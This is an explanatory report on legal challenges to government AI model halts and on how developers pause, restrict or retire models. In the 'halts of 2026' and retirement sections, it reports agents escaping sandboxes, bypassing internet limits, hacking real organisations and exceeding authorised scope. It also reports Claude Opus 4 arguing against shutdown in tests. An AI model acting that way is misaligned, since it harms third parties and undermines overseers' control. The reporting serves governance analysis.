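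A judge might also have told Anthropic to use the department's own procedures first, a requirement called exhaustion. Under the APA, a challenger can skip an internal appeal unless a statute or regulation requires it and the agency suspends its decision in the meantime. Outside the APA, judges have more discretion, but they usually excuse a challenger who would suffer serious harm by waiting or who has no realistic chance of success through the agency's procedures. Anthropic could have relied on the first exception, but the eventual success of its negotiations with Lutnick would have undermined the second.

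### From a phone call to a penalty

A government halt can begin with a request. On 26 June, OpenAI said it was limiting its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". Lutnick also phoned Altman and warned him not to proceed until more agencies had agreed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*.

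A court will not normally review a request that the recipient is free to refuse, but it can examine whether the recipient really was free to refuse. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors notices listing titles it considered unsuitable for young people. It had no power to ban a book, but it reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecution, and police officers visited to ask what they had done about the listed titles. The Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship because the distributors had not really been free to ignore the notices.

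The Court applied this principle to business regulation in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The NRA alleged that New York's chief financial regulator had privately offered to treat the insurer Lloyd's leniently over unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court unanimously let the claim proceed. A challenger must show that someone in the recipient's position could reasonably have understood the official to be threatening adverse action to punish or suppress speech. Judges consider the official's tone and powers, how the recipient reacted, and whether the official mentioned any consequences.

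OpenAI would have had decent evidence of a threat. Lutnick had the power to restrict GPT-5.6, and he had used it against a competitor two weeks earlier. It would have been harder to show that he wanted to suppress speech, because officials seem to have been worried about cyberattacks rather than the model's political output. OpenAI also publicly described the limited release as its own choice and the best route to wider availability.

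A company that the government had refused to approve for GPT-5.6 could have tried to sue instead, with much clearer evidence of causation than the challengers had in *Murthy v. Missouri*. It would still need a legal claim. The First Amendment would not provide one if the government's concern was security, but the APA might, because officials did not publicly invoke ECRA and so might not benefit from its exemption. The company would also have to show that the refusal was final and had legal consequences, even though OpenAI was formally free to ignore it.

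If Amodei had agreed to withdraw Fable 5 when officials asked, a court might likewise have had no order to review. A developer that gives in early may avoid penalties and keep its good relationship with the government, but its customers will find the withdrawal harder to challenge.

An explicit threat is easier to identify than a veiled one, but it may still not be final. When Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum in February, he had not yet chosen between excluding the company and forcing it to supply Claude, so a court could hardly have reviewed his choice under the APA. Anthropic might already have had a constitutional claim. In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), the Supreme Court let an advocacy group challenge a law on false campaign statements before anyone prosecuted the group, because it planned to repeat its statements and faced a credible threat of enforcement.

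The "is informed" letter was probably the first reviewable decision in the June dispute. Commerce could have argued that the letter merely started a process in which Anthropic would apply for a licence and the department would decide. *FTC v. Standard Oil Company of California* (1980) provides some support for that argument, because the Supreme Court refused to review the Federal Trade Commission's decision to begin proceedings against an oil company. But Standard Oil could keep selling oil while it defended itself, whereas Anthropic had to stop serving foreigners immediately.

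*Hawkes* is a better guide. The Corps argued that the peat companies should apply for a permit and sue if they did not get one. The Court replied that they did not need to go through a long and expensive process that would not change the Corps's view that it had jurisdiction over the land. Applying for a licence would likewise not have resolved Anthropic's main legal objection, because Commerce would consider whether a particular export was safe, not whether answering a customer's question was an export. The letter, as quoted by News Times, required an "individually-validated license", which would be an impractical way to approve users of a mass-market product. Commerce's regulations also allow it up to 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, five times as long as the order lasted.

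Under *Sackett*, the possibility that an official will change his mind does not prevent review, even though the government could say that the process worked because Anthropic got the restrictions lifted by talking to Lutnick. The D.C. Circuit reviewed the Defense Department's other designation of Anthropic even though the department had offered the company a chance to contest it, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

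If Commerce refused a licence, the refusal would be a second decision. The department normally warns an applicant that it intends to refuse and allows 20 days for a response. A company can appeal a refusal within the department. A refusal would give a judge more to examine, because Commerce would have considered a specific export and given reasons. But the challenger could still bring only constitutional and ultra vires claims.

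Procedural protection is much stronger when the government seeks a penalty. Commerce must give notice and hold a formal hearing before it imposes a civil penalty under ECRA. In a criminal case, the defendant can argue that the order was invalid, as the defendant did in *United States v. Bozarov*. But these protections are of little practical use to a company that wants to obey the law, because it would have to break the order first, and an executive who does that risks up to 20 years in prison.

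If the president makes the decision, APA review may never be available against the person who decided. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), the Supreme Court refused to review official recommendations to close military bases because the president could still reject them. His final decision was not reviewable under the APA either, because the president is not an "agency". A developer could face the same problem if Commerce recommended a shutdown and the president ordered it. The developer would have to challenge the officials who carried out the order, as Anthropic did successfully with many of the agencies that followed Trump's post.

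### A developer's own decision

*Bennett* does not apply to private companies, but a challenge to a developer's decision can still come too early. Suppose an engineer at Anthropic recommends retiring a model. Users have lost nothing, management may reject the recommendation, and nobody outside the company is likely to know about it.

An announcement can be enough to sue over if it clearly breaks a promise. In *Hochster v. De la Tour* (1853), an English employer hired a courier for a tour starting on 1 June and cancelled the job in May. The court let the courier sue before June because the employer had already refused to perform the contract. US courts generally follow the same rule. A customer with a contract guaranteeing access to Claude Opus 4.5 until March 2027 could have sued as soon as Anthropic announced that it would retire the model on 22 January. A customer without such a guarantee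 would have no breach to sue over, even after the model went offline.

The cut-off date matters most to businesses that depend on the model, because their losses begin then. A customer who wants an injunction should therefore ask for one during the notice period. Someone who wants to preserve the model for research or for its own sake has until the developer deletes the weights to act.

Environmental law offers a useful way to choose among such dates. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, a federal agency must study the environmental effects of a major project before it makes an "irreversible and irretrievable" commitment of resources. In *Sierra Club v. Peterson* (1983), the government wanted to lease national forest land in Idaho and Wyoming to oil companies and study the effects later, when the companies applied to drill. The D.C. Circuit held that this was too late for some of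 the leases, because once the government issued them, it could impose conditions on drilling but could no longer forbid it.

For an AI model, the equivalent moment seems to be the deletion of the last copy of the weights. This is a good reason to require a review before deletion. The developer can take the model out of service during the review, as long as it stores a copy.

The comparison works badly for a shutdown that leaves the weights intact. Such a shutdown may never involve an irreversible step under this test, but Legion LegalTech could still have lost customers for good during a few weeks without Fable 5. Waiting can also be riskier with a dangerous model than with a forest lease. The trees are still there if the government delays the lease, but someone may use the model to attack a hospital before it is shut down. Finally, the environmental statute places its duty on federal agencies,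 while a private developer has no general duty to study the effects of retiring a model before doing so.

### When a challenge comes too late

Lutnick withdrew the June order a week after Legion sued. Legion would have waited much longer for a ruling if the courts had worked at the pace they did in Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June 2026 | Lutnick issues the order |
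| 23 June 2026 | Legion sues |
| 26 June 2026 | Lutnick exempts named users of Mythos 5 |
| 30 June 2026 | Lutnick withdraws the order |
| 10 July 2026 | Preliminary injunction, if it came 17 days after filing, as in California |
| 11 December 2026 | Final judgment, if it came 171 days after filing, as in California |
| 29 June 2027 | Ruling on an immediate appeal, if it took 200 days, as in the D.C. Circuit |

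These estimated times are not unusually long. The federal district court in Washington, where Legion sued, allows up to 21 days before a hearing on a preliminary injunction, even when the challenger shows that the case is urgent. A federal appeal often takes most of a year. A court can issue a temporary restraining order much faster, but the order normally lasts only 14 days, with one possible extension. Congress can set quicker deadlines for particular kinds of case, and the proposed AI Kill Switch Act has its own timetable.

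Once the order was gone, the government could have asked the court to dismiss Legion's case as moot. In the leading case on mootness of this kind, *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), a US citizen sued the government for putting him on the No Fly List, which bars people from commercial flights. The government took him off the list during the case and declared that it would not put him back on "based on the currently available information". The Supreme Court unanimously held that the case was not moot, because the government had not shown that it would leave him off the list if he did similar things in future. The Court applied the same demanding standard to the government as to a private defendant.

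Lutnick gave less assurance than the government gave Fikre, since he expressly reserved the right to consider reimposing the controls. Two weeks later, Kessler still told Congress that Commerce had not needed an interagency review. On similar facts, Lin refused in August to treat the Defense Department's change of conduct as a reason to deny an injunction, because the government was still defending its actions and would not agree to a court order against repeating them.

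The government's best reply is that the facts had changed. Lutnick based the withdrawal on the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, and Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier. Commerce could therefore argue that it was unlikely to act on the same jailbreak again. That would be a good answer to a claim about the jailbreak, but not to a claim that Commerce had no power to treat access to a model as an export, because Commerce could use the same legal theory against Fable 5 after the next jailbreak.

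A separate exception covers disputes that end too quickly for courts to decide them. The challenger must show that this kind of action is too short for full review and that they can reasonably expect to face it again. In *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court applied the exception to government contracts that lasted less than two years. Lutnick's order lasted only eighteen days, but it had no end date and could have continued for years. The government could argue that such orders are not short by nature and that this one was short only because Lutnick withdrew it, so *Fikre* would probably have been the better argument. Anthropic could have shown a risk of repetition more easily than Legion, because Lutnick's warning was addressed to Anthropic.

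A claim for money would have survived the withdrawal, because getting Fable 5 back could not make up for the working days Legion had lost. But the APA does not provide for damages. Legion might have claimed compensation in the Court of Federal Claims on the theory that the government had taken its property, but it would have had to treat the order as authorised, and it had argued the opposite in its lawsuit.

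Legion gave up an advantage by dropping its case. While a case is under way, the government has to show that it will not repeat its conduct, but a challenger who files a new case has to show standing from the start, including a real and imminent threat of injury. The Supreme Court explained in *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000) that a risk of repetition can be too speculative to support a new lawsuit but still serious enough to justify continuing an existing one. A voluntary dismissal normally allows a new suit, so Legion can probably sue again, but it would have to prove that another shutdown is likely.

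## How do developers decide to pause, restrict or retire a model, and who checks them?

Senior executives make most of these decisions, usually on the advice of their own staff. OpenAI has the strongest internal check, because a committee of its nonprofit's board can stop a release. Outside evaluators gained much more access in 2026, and some can publish their findings without the company's permission, but they cannot force a company to pause or prevent it from resuming. OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some of their work between August and November. Each company set its own conditions for resuming, and neither appears to have needed an outsider to confirm that it had met them.

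### OpenAI

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In these frameworks, developers name the dangerous abilities they will test for and the safeguards they will need if they find those abilities.

OpenAI tests whether a model could help people make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or speed up AI research. Staff write one report on the model's abilities and another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, reviews both and recommends whether to deploy the model, as OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains. Under the April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, top executives can accept or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them. OpenAI publishes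 its findings with each frontier release, so there may be no public record of a model it decides not to release.

OpenAI's framework has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI then needs sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model reaches "Critical" if it could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI then needs sufficient safeguards during development too, even if it has no plans to release the model.

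A Critical finding can therefore interrupt training, but only until OpenAI is satisfied with its own safeguards. On 1 September 2026, the company announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold, the highest, for cybersecurity. It began releasing the model two days later but, according to Axios, limited the most powerful cyber tools to a small group of testers.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has been able to delay launches since 2024, when the company made it independent of management, according to Peters, in *OpenAI independent safety board stop model releases*. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it. OpenAI made further commitments in October 2025, when it needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to oppose its corporate restructuring. Under the terms Delaware published, the committee belongs to the nonprofit foundation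 that controls the company. The committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release even if the model is within the framework's risk limits. Kolter is a member of the foundation's board but only an observer on the company's.

These powers explicitly cover stopping a release. Whether the committee could stop a training run is less clear, although it can review how OpenAI develops its models. The committee depends on OpenAI's staff for information. In August 2026, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to an automatically generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). That could weaken the committee if the new groups have less time for the work or are closer to the product teams. OpenAI was preparing a new version of its framework that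 month.

### Anthropic

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether development and deployment can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose some of Anthropic's directors and have no financial stake in the company.

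The board and the Trust must both approve a decision to go ahead if it relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a dangerous model adds little to the danger other companies' models already pose. Either body can then block the plan by refusing. But the policy does not say who decides whether the argument played a major enough role to require their approval, and management writes the assessment.

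Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining why the benefits of its models justify their risks. Anthropic can redact the public version, but at least 200 employees must receive the full one. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and they can take a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer to a board member. The policy has detailed rules for justifying a decision to continue, but no separate procedure for ending a pause.

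*Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, a forum post about the original policy, argues that the Long-Term Benefit Trust will not be a meaningful check in practice. The Trust has since gained some powers, though it still cannot order a pause. From April, it could request an outside review of a Risk Report and had to approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). Its influence over the board may matter more in a serious dispute, since the board can dismiss the chief executive.

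#### The changed promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the more responsible ones would no longer be able to do useful safety research.

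Commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disagreed about whether Anthropic had ever promised to pause even if its competitors did not. The original wording supports those who thought it had. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a sentence requiring the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. That sentence has no exception for competition, although Anthropic later left itself some room to lower its safeguards if a rival had already created a serious risk.

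Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the speed of AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. A competitor could therefore end the delay by catching up, even if Anthropic's model had become no safer.

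In the second situation, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and it will delay until its precautions are at least as good as theirs. The company admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

The policy's doubling threshold may soon matter. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. However, Anthropic revised the definition in July to exclude a model that only offsets a slowdown from other causes, so METR's finding is not enough by itself to trigger a delay.

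### Google DeepMind and Meta

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. When a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must approve the safety case before general release. The company also aims to tell the relevant government authorities if a model poses a serious risk that the company has not dealt with, but it does not give them a say in the decision.

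In its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, Meta said it would stop developing a model that would uniquely enable one of the catastrophic attacks it had identified. If a model would only make such an attack significantly easier, Meta would keep developing it but not release it until it had reduced the risk. Senior leaders would make these decisions. A mistake could be especially hard to correct at Meta, which has published the weights of many of its models.

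### The halts of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic tested their procedures repeatedly in the second half of 2026.

| What stopped | Who announced it | Condition for resuming | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training of its latest models (August) | OpenAI | Stronger safeguards | Largest run restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI's training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models (September) | OpenAI | OpenAI's confidence in additional safeguards | Unclear |
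| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The Wall Street Journal reported it, then OpenAI confirmed a postponement | OpenAI's own safety criteria | No known release, but GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |
| Anthropic's higher-risk training and external cyber evaluations (summer) | Anthropic | No specific test reported | Training pause lasted several weeks, status of some evaluations unclear |
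| Pre-training of Anthropic's next model (November) | Anthropic | Anthropic's satisfaction with its safety and security progress | Delayed until at least January |
| General release of new frontier models by Anthropic (November) | Anthropic | Safety and security that keep up with development | In force on 30 November |

#### OpenAI's pauses

In July, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a cybersecurity test. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The pause included OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding the results the developer wants. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models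 Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) says OpenAI was tightening its sandboxes, network access and permissions during the pause.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. METR had published an independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack two days earlier. It helped outsiders understand what had gone wrong, but METR did not decide whether OpenAI had fixed the problem or could safely resume training.

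The second pause began after an agent in a training run bypassed its internet restrictions on 20 September and reached a public chatbot. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* also lists unauthorised access to government websites among the incidents that led to the pause. OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. According to the Associated Press, the company said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

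Such a condition is almost impossible for outsiders to check because it depends on how confident OpenAI is. Webtekno reported on 1 December that it was still unclear whether the pause had ended. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, which suggests that it had resumed at least some evaluation, but not necessarily the training of more powerful models.

The pause probably hurt OpenAI, which is some evidence that the company took the problem seriously. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had put the company at a competitive disadvantage. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI paused without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. The two executives now want companies to prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross a capability threshold, but they did not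 say who would enforce this.

#### GPT-6.1 Astra

The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra concerned a release rather than training, so it clearly fell within the powers of the Safety and Security Committee. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the October launch because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI later described this as a postponement to give itself more time to meet its safety criteria, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

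OpenAI gave up a planned launch because of its own test results, which counts in favour of its internal process. It is not publicly clear whether executives chose to do this or the committee forced them to. Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released for professional use seven weeks later, passed the tests its predecessor had failed. A published comparison of the two models would answer much of this without revealing how OpenAI trained them.

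#### Anthropic's pauses

In late July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the company paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one involving Mythos 5. Anthropic's August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, describes a narrower pause, limited to higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings in which models practise tasks). Anthropic also halted external cyber evaluations.

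By November, Anthropic had tightened its rules for evaluations and paused some tests that gave models internet access, according to Exame. It is unclear whether all of those tests have resumed.

Anthropic's autumn delay was different because, Amodei said, no incident had caused it. The company moved its next model's pre-training, the first stage of learning from huge amounts of data, from November to January. The Straits Times reports that the delay freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in Anthropic's internal systems. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was unsatisfied with its progress by January. The number of fixes is encouraging but hard to interpret, because Anthropic did not say how many of the issues were serious or how many unresolved issues would make it wait longer.

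On 30 November, Anthropic also announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A release pause does not prevent risks inside the company, because employees can still use an unreleased model and the model can still help build its successor. To slow that process, Anthropic introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. In his essay, Amodei recommended that the industry wait 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's own rule is much weaker than his proposal.

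Amodei still opposes a general halt, calling a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), although he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He hopes that competitors will copy Anthropic's good practices. The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate" and that its position near the front also encourages others to race. The 2026 halts give each of them some support, because two competitors did slow down but each decided for itself how long to wait.

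### Retirement

Developers normally treat retiring a model as a product decision, outside their safety frameworks. OpenAI gave ChatGPT users about two weeks' notice before it removed GPT-4o, while Anthropic's minimum notice period is 60 days. Customers can use the notice period to complain or move to another model, but they have no formal appeal.

In addition to a notice period, Anthropic promised in 2025 to preserve model weights, including those of models it uses heavily inside the company from then on. In the same statement, it promised to interview each model before retirement about its development and use, and to record any preferences the model expresses about future models. It did not commit to acting on those preferences.

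Anthropic gave several reasons for promising to keep model weights, including safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline and replaced, and sometimes behaved badly when it had no acceptable way to prevent this. A model that expects Anthropic to keep its weights may have less reason to resist. This would help only if future models learn about the promise and behave differently because of it, which is far from certain. Anthropic also wanted to help users attached to a particular model and researchers who wanted to study old ones, and it thought models might have morally relevant interests that retirement could affect.

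Anthropic tried the interview with Claude Sonnet 3.6 before retiring it. The model was broadly neutral about its retirement but asked for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to a model. Anthropic adopted a standard interview process and published a support page. After retiring Claude Opus 3, it kept the model available to paying users of its chatbot and gave it a newsletter, because the model had expressed interest in sharing its thoughts.

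An interview can influence such small decisions, but it is a poor check on the decision to retire a model because Anthropic trains the model, asks the questions and decides what to do with the answers. The promise to preserve the weights is more useful, and an outside body could strengthen it by confirming from time to time that the files still exist and work.

### Evaluators inside the company

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute. These terms are a significant concession, since Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought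 significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

METR is the only evaluator with employee-level access at Anthropic. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic Risk Report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic plans a level of access between these two, for evaluators who would receive more information than SecureBio and could publish without approval. OpenAI has promised a similar scheme, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

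Anthropic compared METR's role with that of the inspectors whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison is fair on access, but Anthropic chose METR, whereas a bank cannot choose its inspectors, and their agency can order it to change what it is doing. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in a company they evaluate. Holding no equity removes one conflict of interest, but an evaluator may still worry about losing its access if it is too critical.

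The practices METR can write about include decisions to halt or resume. If Anthropic starts pre-training in January, METR should be able to see much of the evidence and say publicly if it thinks the company has acted too soon. Anthropic would not have to wait for METR's opinion or follow it. The threat of public criticism may still make executives more careful, particularly if employees and customers trust METR more than they trust the company.

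Anthropic's scaling policy also requires outside review of a Risk Report, but only when the report covers a highly capable model and omits important information from the public version, or when the Trust asks for a review. The reviewers can disagree with the company's reasoning and recommend ways to reduce risk. They have 30 days to comment, but the policy does not require Anthropic to wait for their comments before going ahead.

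### The White House accord and state laws

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to strengthen their internal controls, work with outside auditors or evaluators, and have a board committee oversee safety. The Associated Press described this as a promise to "self-police", since the accord is voluntary. The accord mainly covers safety procedures. An auditor could discover that a company had broken its own rules by resuming training, but the accord does not give the auditor power to stop the training.

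California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, explain how they use outside assessors, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The Act did not require an independent audit or specify when developers should pause. It can affect a decision to halt or resume only if the developer's framework includes a relevant commitment. A mandatory audit, like the one Illinois has introduced, has the same limitation if the auditor checks only whether a company followed its own procedures. Anthropic already commissions a yearly review of that kind and says it covers procedure rather than substance.

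Developers can also keep their voluntary promises out of the documents they write for regulators. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets California's law and the EU's code of practice, and says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic also covers California's law in a separate compliance framework. An auditor who checks only the legal document might therefore never examine the conditions under which the company promised to pause.

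## Can a court or public authority overturn a developer's own decision?

Under present US law, a court or public authority usually cannot overturn a developer's own decision to pause, restrict or retire a model. No statute gives customers or the public a general right to a review of such a decision. A challenger who can point to some other legal duty is more likely to win money, documents or a delay than the return of the model. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, thousands of users objected, but no court appears to have ordered the company to bring it back. Railways and telephone companies, by contrast, need permission before they stop a service. Competition law could also let a court forbid an agreement among developers to slow down.

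### Shareholders

Courts start from the business judgment rule, a presumption that directors acted in good faith, on adequate information and in what they honestly believed to be the company's interest. In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), a shareholder in the Chicago Cubs sued because the club refused to install floodlights for night baseball. He said the refusal was losing the club money, and alleged that its president, Philip Wrigley, thought baseball was a daytime sport and worried about the effect of night games on the neighbourhood. The Illinois court dismissed the case because the shareholder had not alleged fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest. A judge would probably treat a decision to retire an expensive model, or delay a risky one, the same way.

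Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in their company's charter. Only shareholders can enforce this duty, and they must together own 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports valuations of $1 trillion or more for both companies as they prepared to go public. At $1 trillion, a stock-market listing would lower the threshold from $20 billion worth of shares to $2 million, making such a lawsuit much easier to bring.

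A lawsuit challenging the directors' decision would still be hard to win. The Delaware statute protects an informed decision by directors who have no conflict of interest, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. The duty also makes a pause easier to defend, because it lets directors give up some profit for safety.

A shareholder who thinks the directors should have paused a system could argue that they failed to oversee a risk central to the business. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, after a listeria outbreak linked to its products killed three people. The board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. Frontier developers have safety procedures, so the shareholder would probably have to show that directors knowingly ignored warnings. Any damages would go to the company.

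Shareholders have a better chance of getting documents. Delaware law lets them inspect board minutes and related papers for a proper purpose, such as investigating credible signs of wrongdoing. An inspection might show who held back GPT-6.1 Astra. But OpenAI's safety committee belongs to the nonprofit foundation, so a shareholder in the company might not be able to see the committee's minutes.

### Attorneys general and consumer lawsuits

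A state attorney general can sue without owning shares or having lost anything. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could try to enforce the commitments OpenAI made to them in 2025, including the safety committee's power to stop a release. Such a suit would help if executives overrode the committee, but not if the committee simply made a poor decision.

Attorneys general can also sue over unfair or deceptive business practices. If a developer misled customers about how long it would keep a model, a court could order refunds and penalties. Private plaintiffs can sue under California's unfair competition law too, but only if the practice cost them money or property. The court can then grant an injunction or make the company return what it took from them, but it cannot award damages.

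In one such case, a San Francisco judge said an alleged stalker's ChatGPT account must stay blocked, Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports. The plaintiff, called Doe, had sued OpenAI for negligence, defective design and unfair competition. Doe's side said the judge took less than one business day to decide. According to the complaint, described in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*, OpenAI's automated system had deactivated the account in August 2025, but an employee reviewed the deactivation the next day and decided it was a mistake.

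Doe had evidence that a particular person posed a danger, and blocking one account hardly burdened OpenAI. A court would need much more evidence before it cut off everyone's access to a model.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. It reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. On 12 August, Altman promised users "plenty of notice" of any future removal. In October he said OpenAI had no plans to retire the model, but he did not promise to keep it permanently. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice.

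Many users liked GPT-4o's warmth, and some relied on it for creative work. OpenAI had given both as reasons for restoring it the first time. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models* also notes concerns about accessibility. The petition *Keep GPT‑4o as a Separate Legacy Model* claims that, before the retirement, ChatGPT often sent users' messages to GPT-5 even when they had selected GPT-4o.

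More than 22,000 people signed a petition to keep GPT-4o, according to razomua.media's *Over 22,000 signatures to keep GPT‑4o*. In its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), the #keep4o movement accused OpenAI of breaking its promises about how long the model would last and how much notice users would get. In May, the #Keep4o Community (2026) was still asking OpenAI to restore the model for paying users or offer it as a paid extra with a daily usage limit. It had also surveyed 645 people for an accessibility study it prepared for state attorneys general.

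#### What users could claim

Users' most obvious claim is for breach of contract, but OpenAI's consumer terms do not guarantee access to a particular model, and they let the company discontinue a service if it gives notice and refunds prepaid, unused fees. Altman's promise of "plenty" of notice is more helpful to users. They could argue that 15 days was too short to meet that promise, and that they had relied on it when they renewed their subscriptions.

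Even if users won their claims, most would receive very little. A user who paid $20 on 28 January for a month of ChatGPT Plus, solely to use GPT-4o, lost the model about halfway through, so her direct loss was about $10. OpenAI's US terms require individual arbitration for most disputes unless the user opted out, which makes it hard to combine thousands of small claims.

Courts are reluctant to order a company to keep running a business. In *Co-operative Insurance v. Argyll Stores* (1997), a supermarket in an English shopping centre closed even though its lease required it to stay open. The House of Lords refused to make it reopen and left the landlord to claim damages. In *Laclede Gas v. Amoco Oil* (1975), however, a US appeals court ordered an oil company to keep supplying propane for housing developments because the buyer could not be sure of finding another long-term supply. A business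 with a multi-year contract for a named model might be able to use that case if it could show that no other model would do the job, but most ChatGPT users could not use it.

Consumer law offers another route if the company advertised a feature and then removed it. Sony had promoted the PlayStation 3's ability to run other operating systems, but removed it with a software update in 2010. Owners sued, and Sony eventually agreed to pay $3.75 million but did not restore the feature. GPT-4o users have a weaker case in one respect, because they subscribed to a monthly service, while Sony's customers had bought a console.

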